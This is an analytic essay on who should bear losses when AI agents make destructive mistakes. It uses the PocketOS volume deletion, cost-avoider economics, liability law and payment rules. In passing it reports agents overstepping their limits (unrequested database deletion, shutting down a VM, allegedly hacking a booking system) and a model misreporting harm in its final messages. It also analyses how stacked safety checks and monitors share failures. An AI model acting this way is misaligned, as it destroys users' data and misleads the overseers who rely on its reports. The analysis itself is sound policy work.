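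The same check also stops some harmless calls. Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls in its tests. At that rate, the company would see four false alarms a day, or roughly 44 for every real mistake the check caught.

Suppose we add a second check that also catches 90% of mistakes. The share of mistakes that gets past both checks is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second check's miss rate on the mistakes that the first one missed. That second rate equals the second check's overall miss rate of one tenth only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. In that case, one hundredth of mistakes would get past both checks, or one every 1,000 days.

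Suppose instead that both checks rely on volume labels, and some labels are wrong, such as "staging-copy" on a live volume. Out of 1,000 mistakes, each check misses 100, including the same 50 because of wrong labels. Each check also misses 50 of the other 950 for its own reasons, and about three of those misses overlap by chance. Together the checks let through about 53 mistakes, compared with ten if their misses were independent.

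| Checks in place | Mistakes that get through in a year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 10 days |
| One that catches 90% | 3.65 | 100 days |
| Two, with unrelated errors | 0.37 | 1,000 days |
| Two that share half their misses | 1.92 | 190 days |
| Ten that share the same misses | 1.83 | 200 days |

Further checks of the same kind hardly help, because none of them can catch the 50 mistakes caused by wrong labels. Similarly, none of the checksums at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology covered the data inside a gateway. Microsoft describes an agent that was instructed to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When a logging service became unavailable during one run, the agent shut down a machine because it matched a pattern. Five checks that need the same logs can all fail together, so their protection is closer to that of one check than of five independent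 checks.

Real checks do share errors. In Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of those if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. They caught six, so adding a person to the classifier removed only about 5% of its misses.

A reviewing model from a different company may not be much more independent. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, differences between incidents accounted for 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models for 2%. In 18 of the 108 simulations, all five models caused harm at least once, and in 51 none did. If each model's failures had fallen at random across the simulations, a rough calculation from their average rates suggests that all five would have caused harm in about six simulations and none in about one. These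 models were doing the tasks, not reviewing someone else's commands, so reviewers' failures could overlap less.

This is a reason to put checks on both sides of the request. The harness can compare the call with the user's instructions, and the service can examine what the volume holds. Because these checks use different records, one can catch what the other misses. Two models that read the same conversation are less likely to catch each other's mistakes. Backups also need to be independent of the volume they protect, and PocketOS's volume backups were not.

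### What an incident review would have to record

The dispute over knowledge is partly factual, since investigators could find out which party had the missing fact in each case. Public records rarely show this. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving agents, including 92 failures without an attacker. Its records describe the agent's permissions, the cause, the consequences and any guardrail, but have no field for who had the information that would have exposed the mistake. The paper also leaves the performance of safeguards out of its analysis because its sources covered this too poorly.

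Wang and colleagues found that reports seldom include the tool output that preceded the harmful action, or even the model version. The agent's own account is a poor substitute, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that current databases usually lack the agent's written reasoning, because reporting is voluntary and the reasoning may be sensitive.

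A useful review of a mistaken deletion would answer these questions:

- Which fact, if someone had acted on it, would have stopped the request?
- Who had that fact at the time, and in which record?
- Was it in the model's input?
- If not, could the harness have got it from the service, or the service from the user?
- Which checks ran, and what information did each one use?

If reviewers usually found the missing fact in the user's instructions, where no service could reach it, the case for putting safeguards in the harness would be stronger. If they usually found it in the service's records, and agents had no way to look it up, the duty would fall mainly on tool providers. If the model already had the fact, the remedy would more likely be training or a warning that spells out the consequence. Wang and colleagues' results suggest a mixture, but they chose incidents to cover many kinds of failure,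 so their proportions don't show how common each kind is.

The answers would have to come from several companies, because different companies hold the harness's log and the service's log. For the PocketOS deletion, the harness's log could answer the third question, but nobody has published it.

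## Which party can prevent the mistake most cheaply

An incident review may show that several parties could have stopped the same deletion. Railway could have delayed it, Cursor's maker could have blocked the command, and PocketOS could have stored its token elsewhere. In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the Yale legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to make the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent that kind of accident at the least cost, bear the loss. That party will then pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the accidents.

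The comparison has to cover the cost of preventing this kind of accident in general. In hindsight, the cheapest way to save PocketOS's database was for Crane to remove one token from one file. But nobody knew beforehand which of Railway's customers had to remove which token, so the comparison has to count the cost of every customer checking every token.

### The Hand formula and a simpler test

Learned Hand, a US federal judge, gave the best-known legal version of this comparison in a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P times L.

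Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of deleting a database worth $500,000, for an expected loss of $5,000 a year. A company would be negligent if it could have removed that risk for $200 a year, but not if the only way to remove it cost $8,000 a year. If a precaution only lowers the risk, the court should compare its cost with the part of the expected loss it would prevent.

A judge who uses the formula has to estimate all three quantities. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed a test that would spare judges that work. The court decides only which party was in the better position to weigh the costs of accidents against the costs of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The test is a form of *strict liability*, which makes a party pay for harm whether or not it was careless. Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred it to both the Hand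 test and the reverse of that test, under which the injurer pays unless the victim could have avoided the accident cheaply.

Both parts of that test matter for agents. Crane knew what his database was worth, but he couldn't add a delay to Railway's API. He could easily have moved the token, but he had no reason to because he didn't know what it permitted. Railway could count deletions and recovery requests, estimate the cost of the extra storage, and change the API for every customer at once.

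*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that act on other companies' platforms, applies a similar principle and assigns responsibility by type of failure. The agent's provider is responsible for actions outside the scope it was given, the platform for negligent authentication or interface security, and the account holder for knowingly overriding required warnings. The PocketOS deletion is the first type of failure and perhaps also the second, depending on whether an API without a delay counts as negligent. *Delegation Rights* acknowledges that its model does not produce a unique liability rule.

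### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a cloud host has 10,000 customers whose agents together wrongly delete $250,000 worth of data in an average year. The host could add a soft delete, the builders of 20 popular harnesses could write rules that recognise the host's deletion commands, or all the customers could review and narrow their tokens' permissions.

| Who acts | Cost of the safeguard | Share of loss averted | Loss that remains | Safeguard plus remaining loss |
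|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 0% | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| The service, with a soft delete | $40,000 | 90% | $25,000 | $65,000 |
| 20 agent builders, with rules | $600,000 | 60% | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| 10,000 customers, with token care | $500,000 | 70% | $75,000 | $575,000 |

The last column is the sum that Calabresi wanted to minimise, and it is by far the lowest for the soft delete. The other two remedies are worse than doing nothing. Token care costs each customer $50 but would save the average customer only $17.50 of an expected $25 annual loss.

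The result reverses for small services. Suppose 500 of them each lose their customers $5,000 a year, or $2.5 million in total. Adding a soft delete would cost each service $20,000, or $10 million in total, which is four times the loss. The 20 agent builders could instead add one general check that asks users to confirm any destructive-looking web request to any service. This would cost $1 million, including the time users spend answering, and avert 60% of the loss, or $1.5 million. The builders are the cheapest cost avoiders here because one check covers all 500 services.

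This holds so clearly only if the small services' $20,000 is a yearly cost. If it were a single payment for code that lasted five years, each service would spend $4,000 a year to avert $4,500 in losses. The general check would still be the better choice, since it would save $500,000 a year after its costs, compared with $250,000 for the 500 separate fixes. Once the check was in place, a service's own fix would avert only $1,800 a year, less than its $4,000 yearly cost.

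The large host should add its soft delete either way. If the general check also stopped 60% of mistakes there, the host's customers would still lose $100,000 a year. A soft delete would prevent $90,000 of that loss for $40,000.

### When both parties should take care

Economists distinguish unilateral accidents, where only one party can reduce the risk, from bilateral ones, where both can. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) analyse the two separately in their encyclopedia chapter on strict liability and negligence. In a bilateral accident, naming a single cheapest cost avoider may be a mistake, because the total cost can be lowest when each party takes some care.

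Suppose that 200 of the large host's customers hold all the data that would be expensive to lose. If only those customers look after their tokens, the cost of doing so falls to $10,000. With the soft delete already running, their care prevents 70% of the remaining $25,000 in losses, provided the two safeguards fail for unrelated reasons. The total cost drops from $65,000 to $57,500, so both the host and these customers should act.

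If the host had to repay every loss in full, those 200 customers would have no reason to spend their $50. Lawmakers can address this by reducing compensation for claimants who were also careless. Ordinary negligence law can have a similar effect, because a host that took reasonable care owes nothing and its customers bear any remaining loss.

### What contracts do with the loss

At present, a contract usually decides who bears the loss before anyone compares the costs of preventing it. Software suppliers commonly exclude liability for lost data and lost profits and cap the rest at the fees a customer paid over some earlier period, often a year. Under a one-year cap, a customer who pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200 for a database worth $50,000. The economic argument for these terms is that the supplier can't tell which customers hold valuable data, while customers know what their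 own data is worth and can buy extra backups. The argument is weaker for a precaution that only the supplier can take, such as a delay before deletion.

Banks rewrote their terms for agents in October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents sign in with a customer's own credentials. Wells Fargo allows agents, but its new terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan's new agreement also treats everything an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, told customers who use such agents, "There's a liability transfer." The National Law Review dates the JPMorgan agreement to 1 January 2027, while More, in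 *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, says it took effect on 27 October.

Wells Fargo's clause puts the loss on the person who chose the agent and can stop using it. The bank could hold a large transfer for a day, but that person can't make it do so. The clause gives customers a reason to choose agents carefully but gives the bank no reason to build the hold. A bank can ban agents completely at little cost to itself, but Calabresi's sum would also have to include what customers lose by going without agents that work.

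Some agent builders accept part of the loss. Meta's personal agent, Muse, comes with free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for damage, loss and other issues, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. The cover includes price drops, which suggests that Meta had shopping in mind, so it's unclear whether it would extend to a mistaken bank transfer.

Contracts also have limits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* warns that courts may find terms that put all responsibility on users unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, and refuse to enforce them. And a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else, who had no contract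 with the agent's builder.

### The US rule on electronic errors

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It lets an "electronic agent", a program that acts without a person's review, form a binding contract. The official commentary treats such a program as its user's tool, so if a company's computer issues a purchase order, the company has placed the order. An AI agent's order will therefore probably bind its deployer.

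Section 10 makes an exception for errors an individual makes while dealing with another party's electronic agent. The individual can cancel if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. To do so, the individual must report the error promptly, return whatever arrived, and not have benefited from it. The other party can't remove this right by contract.

Lawyers disagree about whether the exception covers an agent's own mistakes. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) concludes that a user can reverse a transaction if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads the exception similarly broadly. The official commentary limits it to errors that a person makes and leaves the electronic agent's errors to other rules, chiefly the general law of mistake. On that view, someone who types 100 instead of 10 into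 a shop's ordering program may be able to cancel, but someone whose own agent misreads "10" as "100" can't rely on the exception. Courts don't have to follow the commentary, but it is the safer guide to what the drafters intended.

Another part of Section 10 comes close to Calabresi's principle. Massachusetts's version, the General Court's *Section 10*, covers two parties who agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one of them followed it, and the other would have detected the error by doing the same, the one who complied can avoid the effect of the mistaken message. According to the commentary, the party who ignored the procedure was in the best position to avoid the problem.

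None of this would have helped PocketOS. Crane's agent, not an individual dealing with Railway's system, made the error, and Crane's complaint was not about goods he could return. Unlike cancelling a sale, which can restore both sides to where they started, cancelling a deletion request doesn't bring the data back.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. EU countries must apply it to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the agent's manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, and no contract can remove its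 liability to the victim.

The Directive excludes most of the losses that agents have caused so far. Only people can claim, not companies, and they can't claim for purely financial losses or for destroyed data they used for work, even partly. PocketOS would have had no claim. Someone in Europe whose agent deleted family photographs might have one, unless a free backup existed, because then there may be no loss to compensate.

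For claims that do qualify, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a warning doesn't change that. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. These rules would make it hard for an agent builder to rely on a notice that agents make mistakes.

The service could also be liable, because a court must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that customers connect to it. But a later improvement is not enough to prove that the earlier version was defective, so a change like Railway's would not by itself settle a claim about the old API. If both the agent and the service are defective, the victim can recover the full amount from either, without waiting for the companies to settle which of them could have prevented the loss more cheaply. The company that pays can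 then seek a share from the other under national law. A court can still reduce the award if the victim was at fault, which might include leaving a powerful token in an open file.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In a survey updated in June 2026, the law firm Covington (2025) found that nine countries had chosen to keep this defence, while Finland's draft law left it out. An agent builder would struggle to use it for a mistaken deletion now that several such incidents are public. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that, because of published incidents, deployers know or ought to know that agents can take unauthorised, irreversible actions.

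National rules still differ. Italy's Decree 160/2026 gives anyone harmed by an AI system a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against liability insurers, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. Its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal for AI liability rules in 2025. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want it back, while centre-right members consider the existing AI Act sufficient.

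### Courts, and the dispute over fault

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no court has ruled on an agent's act as such, and no legal regime yet apportions responsibility among the service, the agent builder and the deployer. Two 2024 rulings suggest that courts won't let a company blame its software, and that a supplier may share the responsibility. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the claim was true. The first case concerned wrong information and the second concerned hiring, and neither settles how a service, an agent builder and a deployer would divide the loss from a deletion.

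Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. A claimant would then have to show that the company was negligent in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks the companies that train the most advanced models are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with some responsibility falling on companies that host or deploy them badly.

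In the worked example, the large host would do much the same under negligence as under strict liability. Under negligence, it would be careless not to add a soft delete, which costs $40,000 and would avert $225,000 in losses. Once the host adds it, customers bear the remaining $25,000. Under strict liability, the host also adds the soft delete but pays the $25,000 itself.

For the 500 small services, who is liable matters more than which liability rule applies. Under strict liability, each service would pay its customers $5,000 a year, and none would buy a $20,000 fix. If the agent builders were liable instead, each of the 20 could avert $75,000 of claims by spending $50,000 on the general check. Holding only tool providers liable would compensate the victims but would not make deletions less frequent.

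Strict liability also depends on what lawmakers compare an agent to. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) explains that if the agent is like an employee, its deployer takes on its whole share of the fault, as employers do. In the PocketOS case, this would have let the car rental firms claim against PocketOS, but it would not have helped PocketOS itself. If the agent is like a product, the claim is against the company that made it.

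### Objections to choosing by cost

The costs in the worked example are invented because nobody has published real ones. Railway added its delay quickly, which suggests it was cheap, but the company has not disclosed what the extra storage costs. According to *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo thought this difficulty made the whole approach unworkable. He argued that technology changes too fast for courts to identify the cheaper cost avoider, and that strict liability is more certain because it doesn't require them to.

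Some of these comparisons hold even if the estimates are poor. The large host's soft delete could cost five times as much as assumed and still cost less than the loss it averts. The comparison is closer for the small services, as the five-year calculation shows. Rizzo's alternative is to hold liable whoever proximately caused the damage, but that still requires a choice, because an agent's deletion passes through a model, a harness and a service, and each could arguably be the proximate cause.

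Better models will also change the calculation. If mistakes at the large host fell tenfold, as destructive actions did on Anthropic's test between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the yearly loss would be $25,000 and a $40,000 soft delete would cost more than it saved. But if customers also ran ten times as many agents, the loss would return to $250,000. The example also leaves out human error, which a soft delete protects against. Because these figures can change, a court that named a cheapest cost avoider in 2026 might have to reconsider a few years later, but companies need to know their duties before they design their systems.

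Other critics object to the goal. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) agrees that liability should follow the party best placed to control the risk in advance, but it also calls for guaranteed compensation for harm in high-impact areas. These aims can conflict, because the company that can prevent a loss most cheaply may be too small to pay for it. Justice Traynor's opinion in *Escola* (1944), cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, defended strict liability for manufacturers, arguing that they can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. That argument favours holding a large company liable even when another party could have prevented the mistake more cheaply.

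Cost comparisons can also be unfair to the person closest to the accident. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* warns of a "moral crumple zone", in which blame falls on a human operator who had little control. Someone who approved a deletion prompt can look like the cheapest cost avoider if only the effort of clicking "no" is counted. But most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, so the cost of prevention also includes the time needed to read every earlier prompt with the same care.

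## Whether each party has a reason to pay for protection

The party that can prevent a loss most cheaply may not be the one that suffers it. In the earlier example, a $40,000 soft delete would prevent 90% of the losses from mistaken deletions and save customers $225,000 a year, but the host will weigh the $40,000 against its own losses. Suppose the customers' losses fall on 100 customers who each pay the host $1,200 a year. If 20 of them leave and all 100 complain, at $50 of staff time per complaint, the deletions cost the host $29,000 a year. The soft delete would save the host $26,100 of that, which is less than it costs. It would pay for itself only if about a third of the customers left.

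An *externality* is a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose choice causes it. A host's customers are only partly outsiders, because they can ask for better protection or move elsewhere. In the example, the host's 10,000 customers could fund the soft delete by each paying $4 more a year, and would save an average of $22.50 each. But they will pay only if they know the protection is missing, and Crane thought PocketOS had it. The people who arrived at the rental counters to collect their cars had no dealings with Railway or Cursor.

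An agent builder sells speed and autonomy. Each approval prompt slows every user, while a mistaken deletion badly hurts one user and may cost the builder one subscription. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson described a similar pattern in operating systems. He argued that platforms shipped with weak security partly because strict controls made work harder for the developers their vendors needed to attract. He considered it rational for a company in such a market to ship early and fix security later.

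The model's maker is even further removed, since it often sells to the builder, whose harness decides which calls run, and may have no contract with the person who loses the data. Its reputation can still suffer, though not from a deletion that nobody reports. Gizmodo's headline about PocketOS named Claude and left out Cursor, and OpenAI gave up a release because the model exceeded its users' authorisation.

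### Two deletions through one endpoint

Two Railway customers lost live databases in April 2026 through the same API operation, volumeDelete. On 13 April, the customer antjanlaban's database wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place, and the customer deleted the wrong one. The posts about it use the words "I deleted" and mention no agent.

The customer asked Railway for any copy it might have, even a low-level snapshot of the disk. In *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was permanent, as the documentation said, and asked the customer not to open duplicate threads. The duplicate thread, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), got no reply. Neither thread shows whether the customer got the data back.

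PocketOS lost its volume eleven days later. Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly named Railway's chief executive and head of solutions on X.

| | 13 April | 24 April, PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the request | The customer, according to the customer's posts | An agent that nobody had asked to delete anything |
| Where the customer complained | Railway's support forum | X, in a post that spread widely |
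| Railway's first answer | Deletion through the API is permanent | The chief executive wrote that it shouldn't be possible |
| The data | Outcome unknown | Railway recovered it within about three days |
| The API | Unchanged | 48-hour recovery window by 28 April |

The contrast suggests that publicity led Railway to add the recovery window. The API had behaved in the same documented way both times, and an employee defended that behaviour after the first loss. Railway says it shipped the window after seeing an agent delete a production database, which was the second loss. Publicity may also explain the data recovery, since the employee who answered on 13 April did not mention Railway's offsite disaster backups.

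Two cases can't establish the cause, however. The first customer got an answer from a support employee, who couldn't order a change to the API, and the second got one from the chief executive, who could. PocketOS's outage also stranded other businesses, and Railway may have seen an agent with an overly powerful token as a new and growing problem, unlike a customer's mistake. Railway may also have acted because it had seen two such losses in two weeks.

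Railway also says that it was already working on protections of this kind, and Abdelwahab wrote that the company had built many of the pieces before the incident. When sungkhum asked about Railway's plans in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, someone who appears to be an employee replied that dashboard deletions had had a grace period "for some time". Neither of them said that work on the API had begun before 24 April. Railway finished the change within four days, which is consistent with either a small job started from scratch or a larger one already half done.

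Railway had also added a similar protection a year earlier without a public scandal. Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) introduced a 48-hour wait before the deletion of a whole project, and explained that customers kept writing to support after deleting the wrong one. Railway could restore only some of those projects. Answering such messages costs a host money, so enough private complaints give it a reason to act. Far fewer customers probably delete volumes through an API than click a button in a dashboard, which may be why the API kept deleting volumes immediately for another year. A host that responds to the number of complaints will be slow to fix a rare mistake, even one that destroys a company's only database.

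### Cash machines and disputed payments

Anderson's best-known example of misplaced incentives comes from disputes over cash machines. In the United States, if a customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but spent it more effectively, and they had much less fraud.

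British and American banks used quite similar technology, so the equipment doesn't explain the difference, Tyler Moore of the University of Tulsa writes in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*. Moore looks for the same effect in crimes that Americans reported to the FBI. In 2023, victims reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud and phishing, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which intermediaries are usually not liable, such as fake investments and fake invoices. From 2021 to 2023, the first total fell by 31% and the second rose by 72%.

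These figures are weaker evidence than the cash machine cases, because the crimes differ in more than who is liable. Investment fraud accounted for $4.6 billion of the 2023 losses, and a criminal who persuades someone to invest their savings may take more than a card thief, whoever is liable. Victims whose banks repay them may also have less reason to report a loss to the FBI.

Moore's own experience as a victim is closer to the problem with agents. In April 2024 he misread a text from his wife as confirming a PayPal request and sent $789.99 to a scammer. PayPal closed his dispute after 18 minutes, having correctly found no unauthorised use. He had sent the money himself, just as Railway's API had received a valid token. The payment did not clear for more than a day afterwards, and Moore thinks a prompt call to his bank would probably have stopped it, but PayPal's messages never suggested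 one. A waiting period does little good if the company that runs it has no reason to tell the customer about it, though Railway does email a restoration link.

Liability can also lead to checks that mainly shift blame. Anderson wrote in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. Anderson (2012) gives the example of the extra password that Visa and Mastercard introduced for online purchases. Anderson considered it poorly designed, but merchants adopted it because they got lower fees and better liability terms. In many countries, banks then charged disputed payments to the cardholder, on the grounds that the password had been used.

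An agent builder held liable only for unapproved deletions could likewise ask users to approve every action, then cite their approval as a defense. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, so such a rule would do far more to shield the builder from liability than to protect anyone's data. To avoid this, a liability rule would also have to cover losses that follow an approval.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

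Payments are the one area where companies have begun to write rules about losses from agents. In the United States, existing law leaves much of the loss with the customer. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, explains that the law presumes a consumer authorised a bank transfer if they gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what they intended.

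Credit cards offer more protection, because a cardholder can dispute a purchase that did not arrive as agreed. The shop then usually bears the loss. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that in a chargeback for an unauthorised payment, the card's issuer repays the cardholder, then recovers the money through the shop's bank unless the shop can prove that the cardholder authorised the payment. But the shop did not choose the agent and usually can't see its instructions.

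Visa published a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Goodwin reports that a company offering agent payments must register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records. The vendor blog TinyFish quotes a clause that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". If the quotation is accurate, the cardholder bears the loss when the agent's provider fails to take the care Visa requires. The provider still has some reason to comply, since it risks fines from the network and contract claims from its users.

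Mastercard's public rules don't mention agents, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons, and the company deals with them through its own payment products instead. In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Reshmi Suresh of the payment processor Worldpay finds that outright fraud is reasonably well covered, with the issuer usually bearing the loss. Worldpay's customers are the merchants that would pay if the issuer didn't. Suresh finds no clear answer for a shopper whose agent misunderstood an instruction, a mistake comparable to an agent deleting the wrong volume.

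In April 2026, American Express announced that it would in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by "AI agent error", provided the agent is registered and sends American Express an authenticated record of what the customer wanted. It had not yet published the terms. If American Express absorbs these losses, it will have the same motive to prevent them that American banks had with cash machines, and it can refuse to register careless agents. It is also well placed to detect errors because it issues the card, runs the network and deals with the merchant. But Suresh points out that the promise covers the cardholder and leaves open what the merchant pays. If American Express recovers the money from merchants, it will have much less reason to prevent errors.

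A builder could also avoid the card rules by choosing another way to pay. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay a website immediately in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. Neither the buyer nor the merchant has a right to reverse the payment. If card networks made agent builders pay for mistakes, some builders might move purchases to a system where the buyer bears the loss and payments are harder to undo.

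### Reasons to pay anyway

Reputation can make a company bear part of a loss that no contract assigns to it. Railway's chief executive spent part of a weekend on PocketOS's problem. But the publicity did Railway no obvious lasting harm. The research firm Sacra estimates in *Railway* that the company's annual revenue rate grew from $20 million at the end of 2025 to $100 million in September 2026. A host that had neither recovered the data nor changed its API might have fared worse.

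Reputation also works poorly when customers can't compare products before an accident. Anderson illustrates this with a market of 100 good used cars, each worth $3,000, and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers offer the average, about $2,000. The owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and soon only the bad cars remain. Similarly, a host with recoverable deletion and one without may look identical on a pricing page. Crane asked hosts to publish a recovery time, which would help customers tell them apart.

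Agents are also a growing source of business for hosts. Abdelwahab describes tools that Railway built for them, including a server that lets agents connect with short-lived tokens without leaving any on the user's disk. A host that depends on inexperienced customers arriving through agents has a reason to make their mistakes recoverable. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a US trade group for banks, credits a similar protection, the 1978 law that limited consumers' liability for unauthorised transfers, with giving people the confidence to pay electronically. A waiting period suits this commercial interest well, but an approval prompt suits it badly because it interrupts the agent.

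Large buyers can demand protection in a contract. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift the risk of disputed purchases to the company running the agent, whereas smaller ones are unlikely to have leverage. Small customers benefit only if the supplier gives everyone the protection the large buyer asked for. Anderson observes that software companies often disable features for customers on the cheapest plan, and quotes the nineteenth-century economist Jules Dupuit on why French trains had third-class carriages without roofs. Roofs would have cost little, but with them, passengers who could afford second class would have travelled third. A host could reserve a longer recovery window for its most expensive plan for the same reason.

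Insurers could compare safeguards on everyone's behalf by charging less to companies whose hosts and harnesses have good ones. So far, many have moved to avoid the risk instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition that includes any system that creates text or code, which would cover programming agents. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

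The exclusions matter less for deleted data than they seem to, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries to other people and physical damage to their property. Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber policies and policies for technology errors may still cover losses involving AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that filings for exclusions had surged, but that nobody would know how widely insurers used them until policies came up for renewal. An exclusion leaves the insured company with the loss, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. But if that company is a deployer like PocketOS, the exclusion puts no pressure on the host or the agent builder, and the insurer no longer has a reason to ask about their safeguards.

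### Figures that would show whether these reasons are enough

Railway's own records could settle most of the question about its two losses by showing when work on the API change began, how many customers had lost volumes through the API before April, and how many of them recovered their data. If customers who complained privately recovered their data as often as those who complained in public, publicity would matter less than the April cases suggest.

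A wider study could record when each of many hosts first learned that a given operation had caused a loss, whether the press reported it, and when the host added protection. News reports alone would miss hosts that fixed the problem quietly. Researchers would also need to know what share of customers leave after losing data, which hosts can find in their billing records. In the invented example, the host has enough reason to act if a third of these customers leave, but too little if a fifth do.

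Payments by shopping agents may offer the clearest test, once there are enough of them. Luke Gebb of American Express told Fortune (2026) in April that there had probably been as many press releases about agent shopping as transactions. If American Express does absorb the cost of agents' errors while Visa's cardholders bear theirs, researchers could compare how many wrong purchases each network stops before payment, and how much cardholders, merchants and issuers together lose on the rest. The comparison should be fair because the same agent, given the same instructions, should misunderstand them about equally often with either card.

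## What it costs a service to treat agents and people differently

American Express plans to cover errors by agents only if they register and authenticate themselves, so it will know which purchases those agents made. In April, Railway did not know that a request came from an agent because its API, as Abdelwahab explains, treated it like one from a deployment script. A service that wants special rules for agents needs some additional sign that a request comes from one.

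### Four signs that the caller is an agent

The easiest way to mark a request as coming from an agent is for the client to name itself. Web requests usually carry a User-Agent field naming the program that sent them, but nobody verifies it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that anyone can copy another program's name, and that an agent driving an ordinary browser may send the browser's name so that pages display properly.

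A service can also offer agents a separate login, and *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposes a way to do this. WorkOS, which sells login software, describes the steps. The user sees the agent named on the consent screen, the agent proves its own identity when it collects its token, and the token then identifies the user, the application and the agent. The service could refuse certain operations to any token that identifies an agent. But this covers only agents that log in this way, and an agent that finds a person's token in a file can use that instead.

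The third sign is a signature on each request, under a scheme called Web Bot Auth. An agent builder that wants services to recognise its agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one, and publishes the public one at an address on its website. The agent signs its requests with the private key and includes the address. The service fetches the public key from there and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, whoever controls that address vouches for the signer.

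Meunier and Major caution that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can move to a new address, because the scheme is for "honest clients that want to be recognised".

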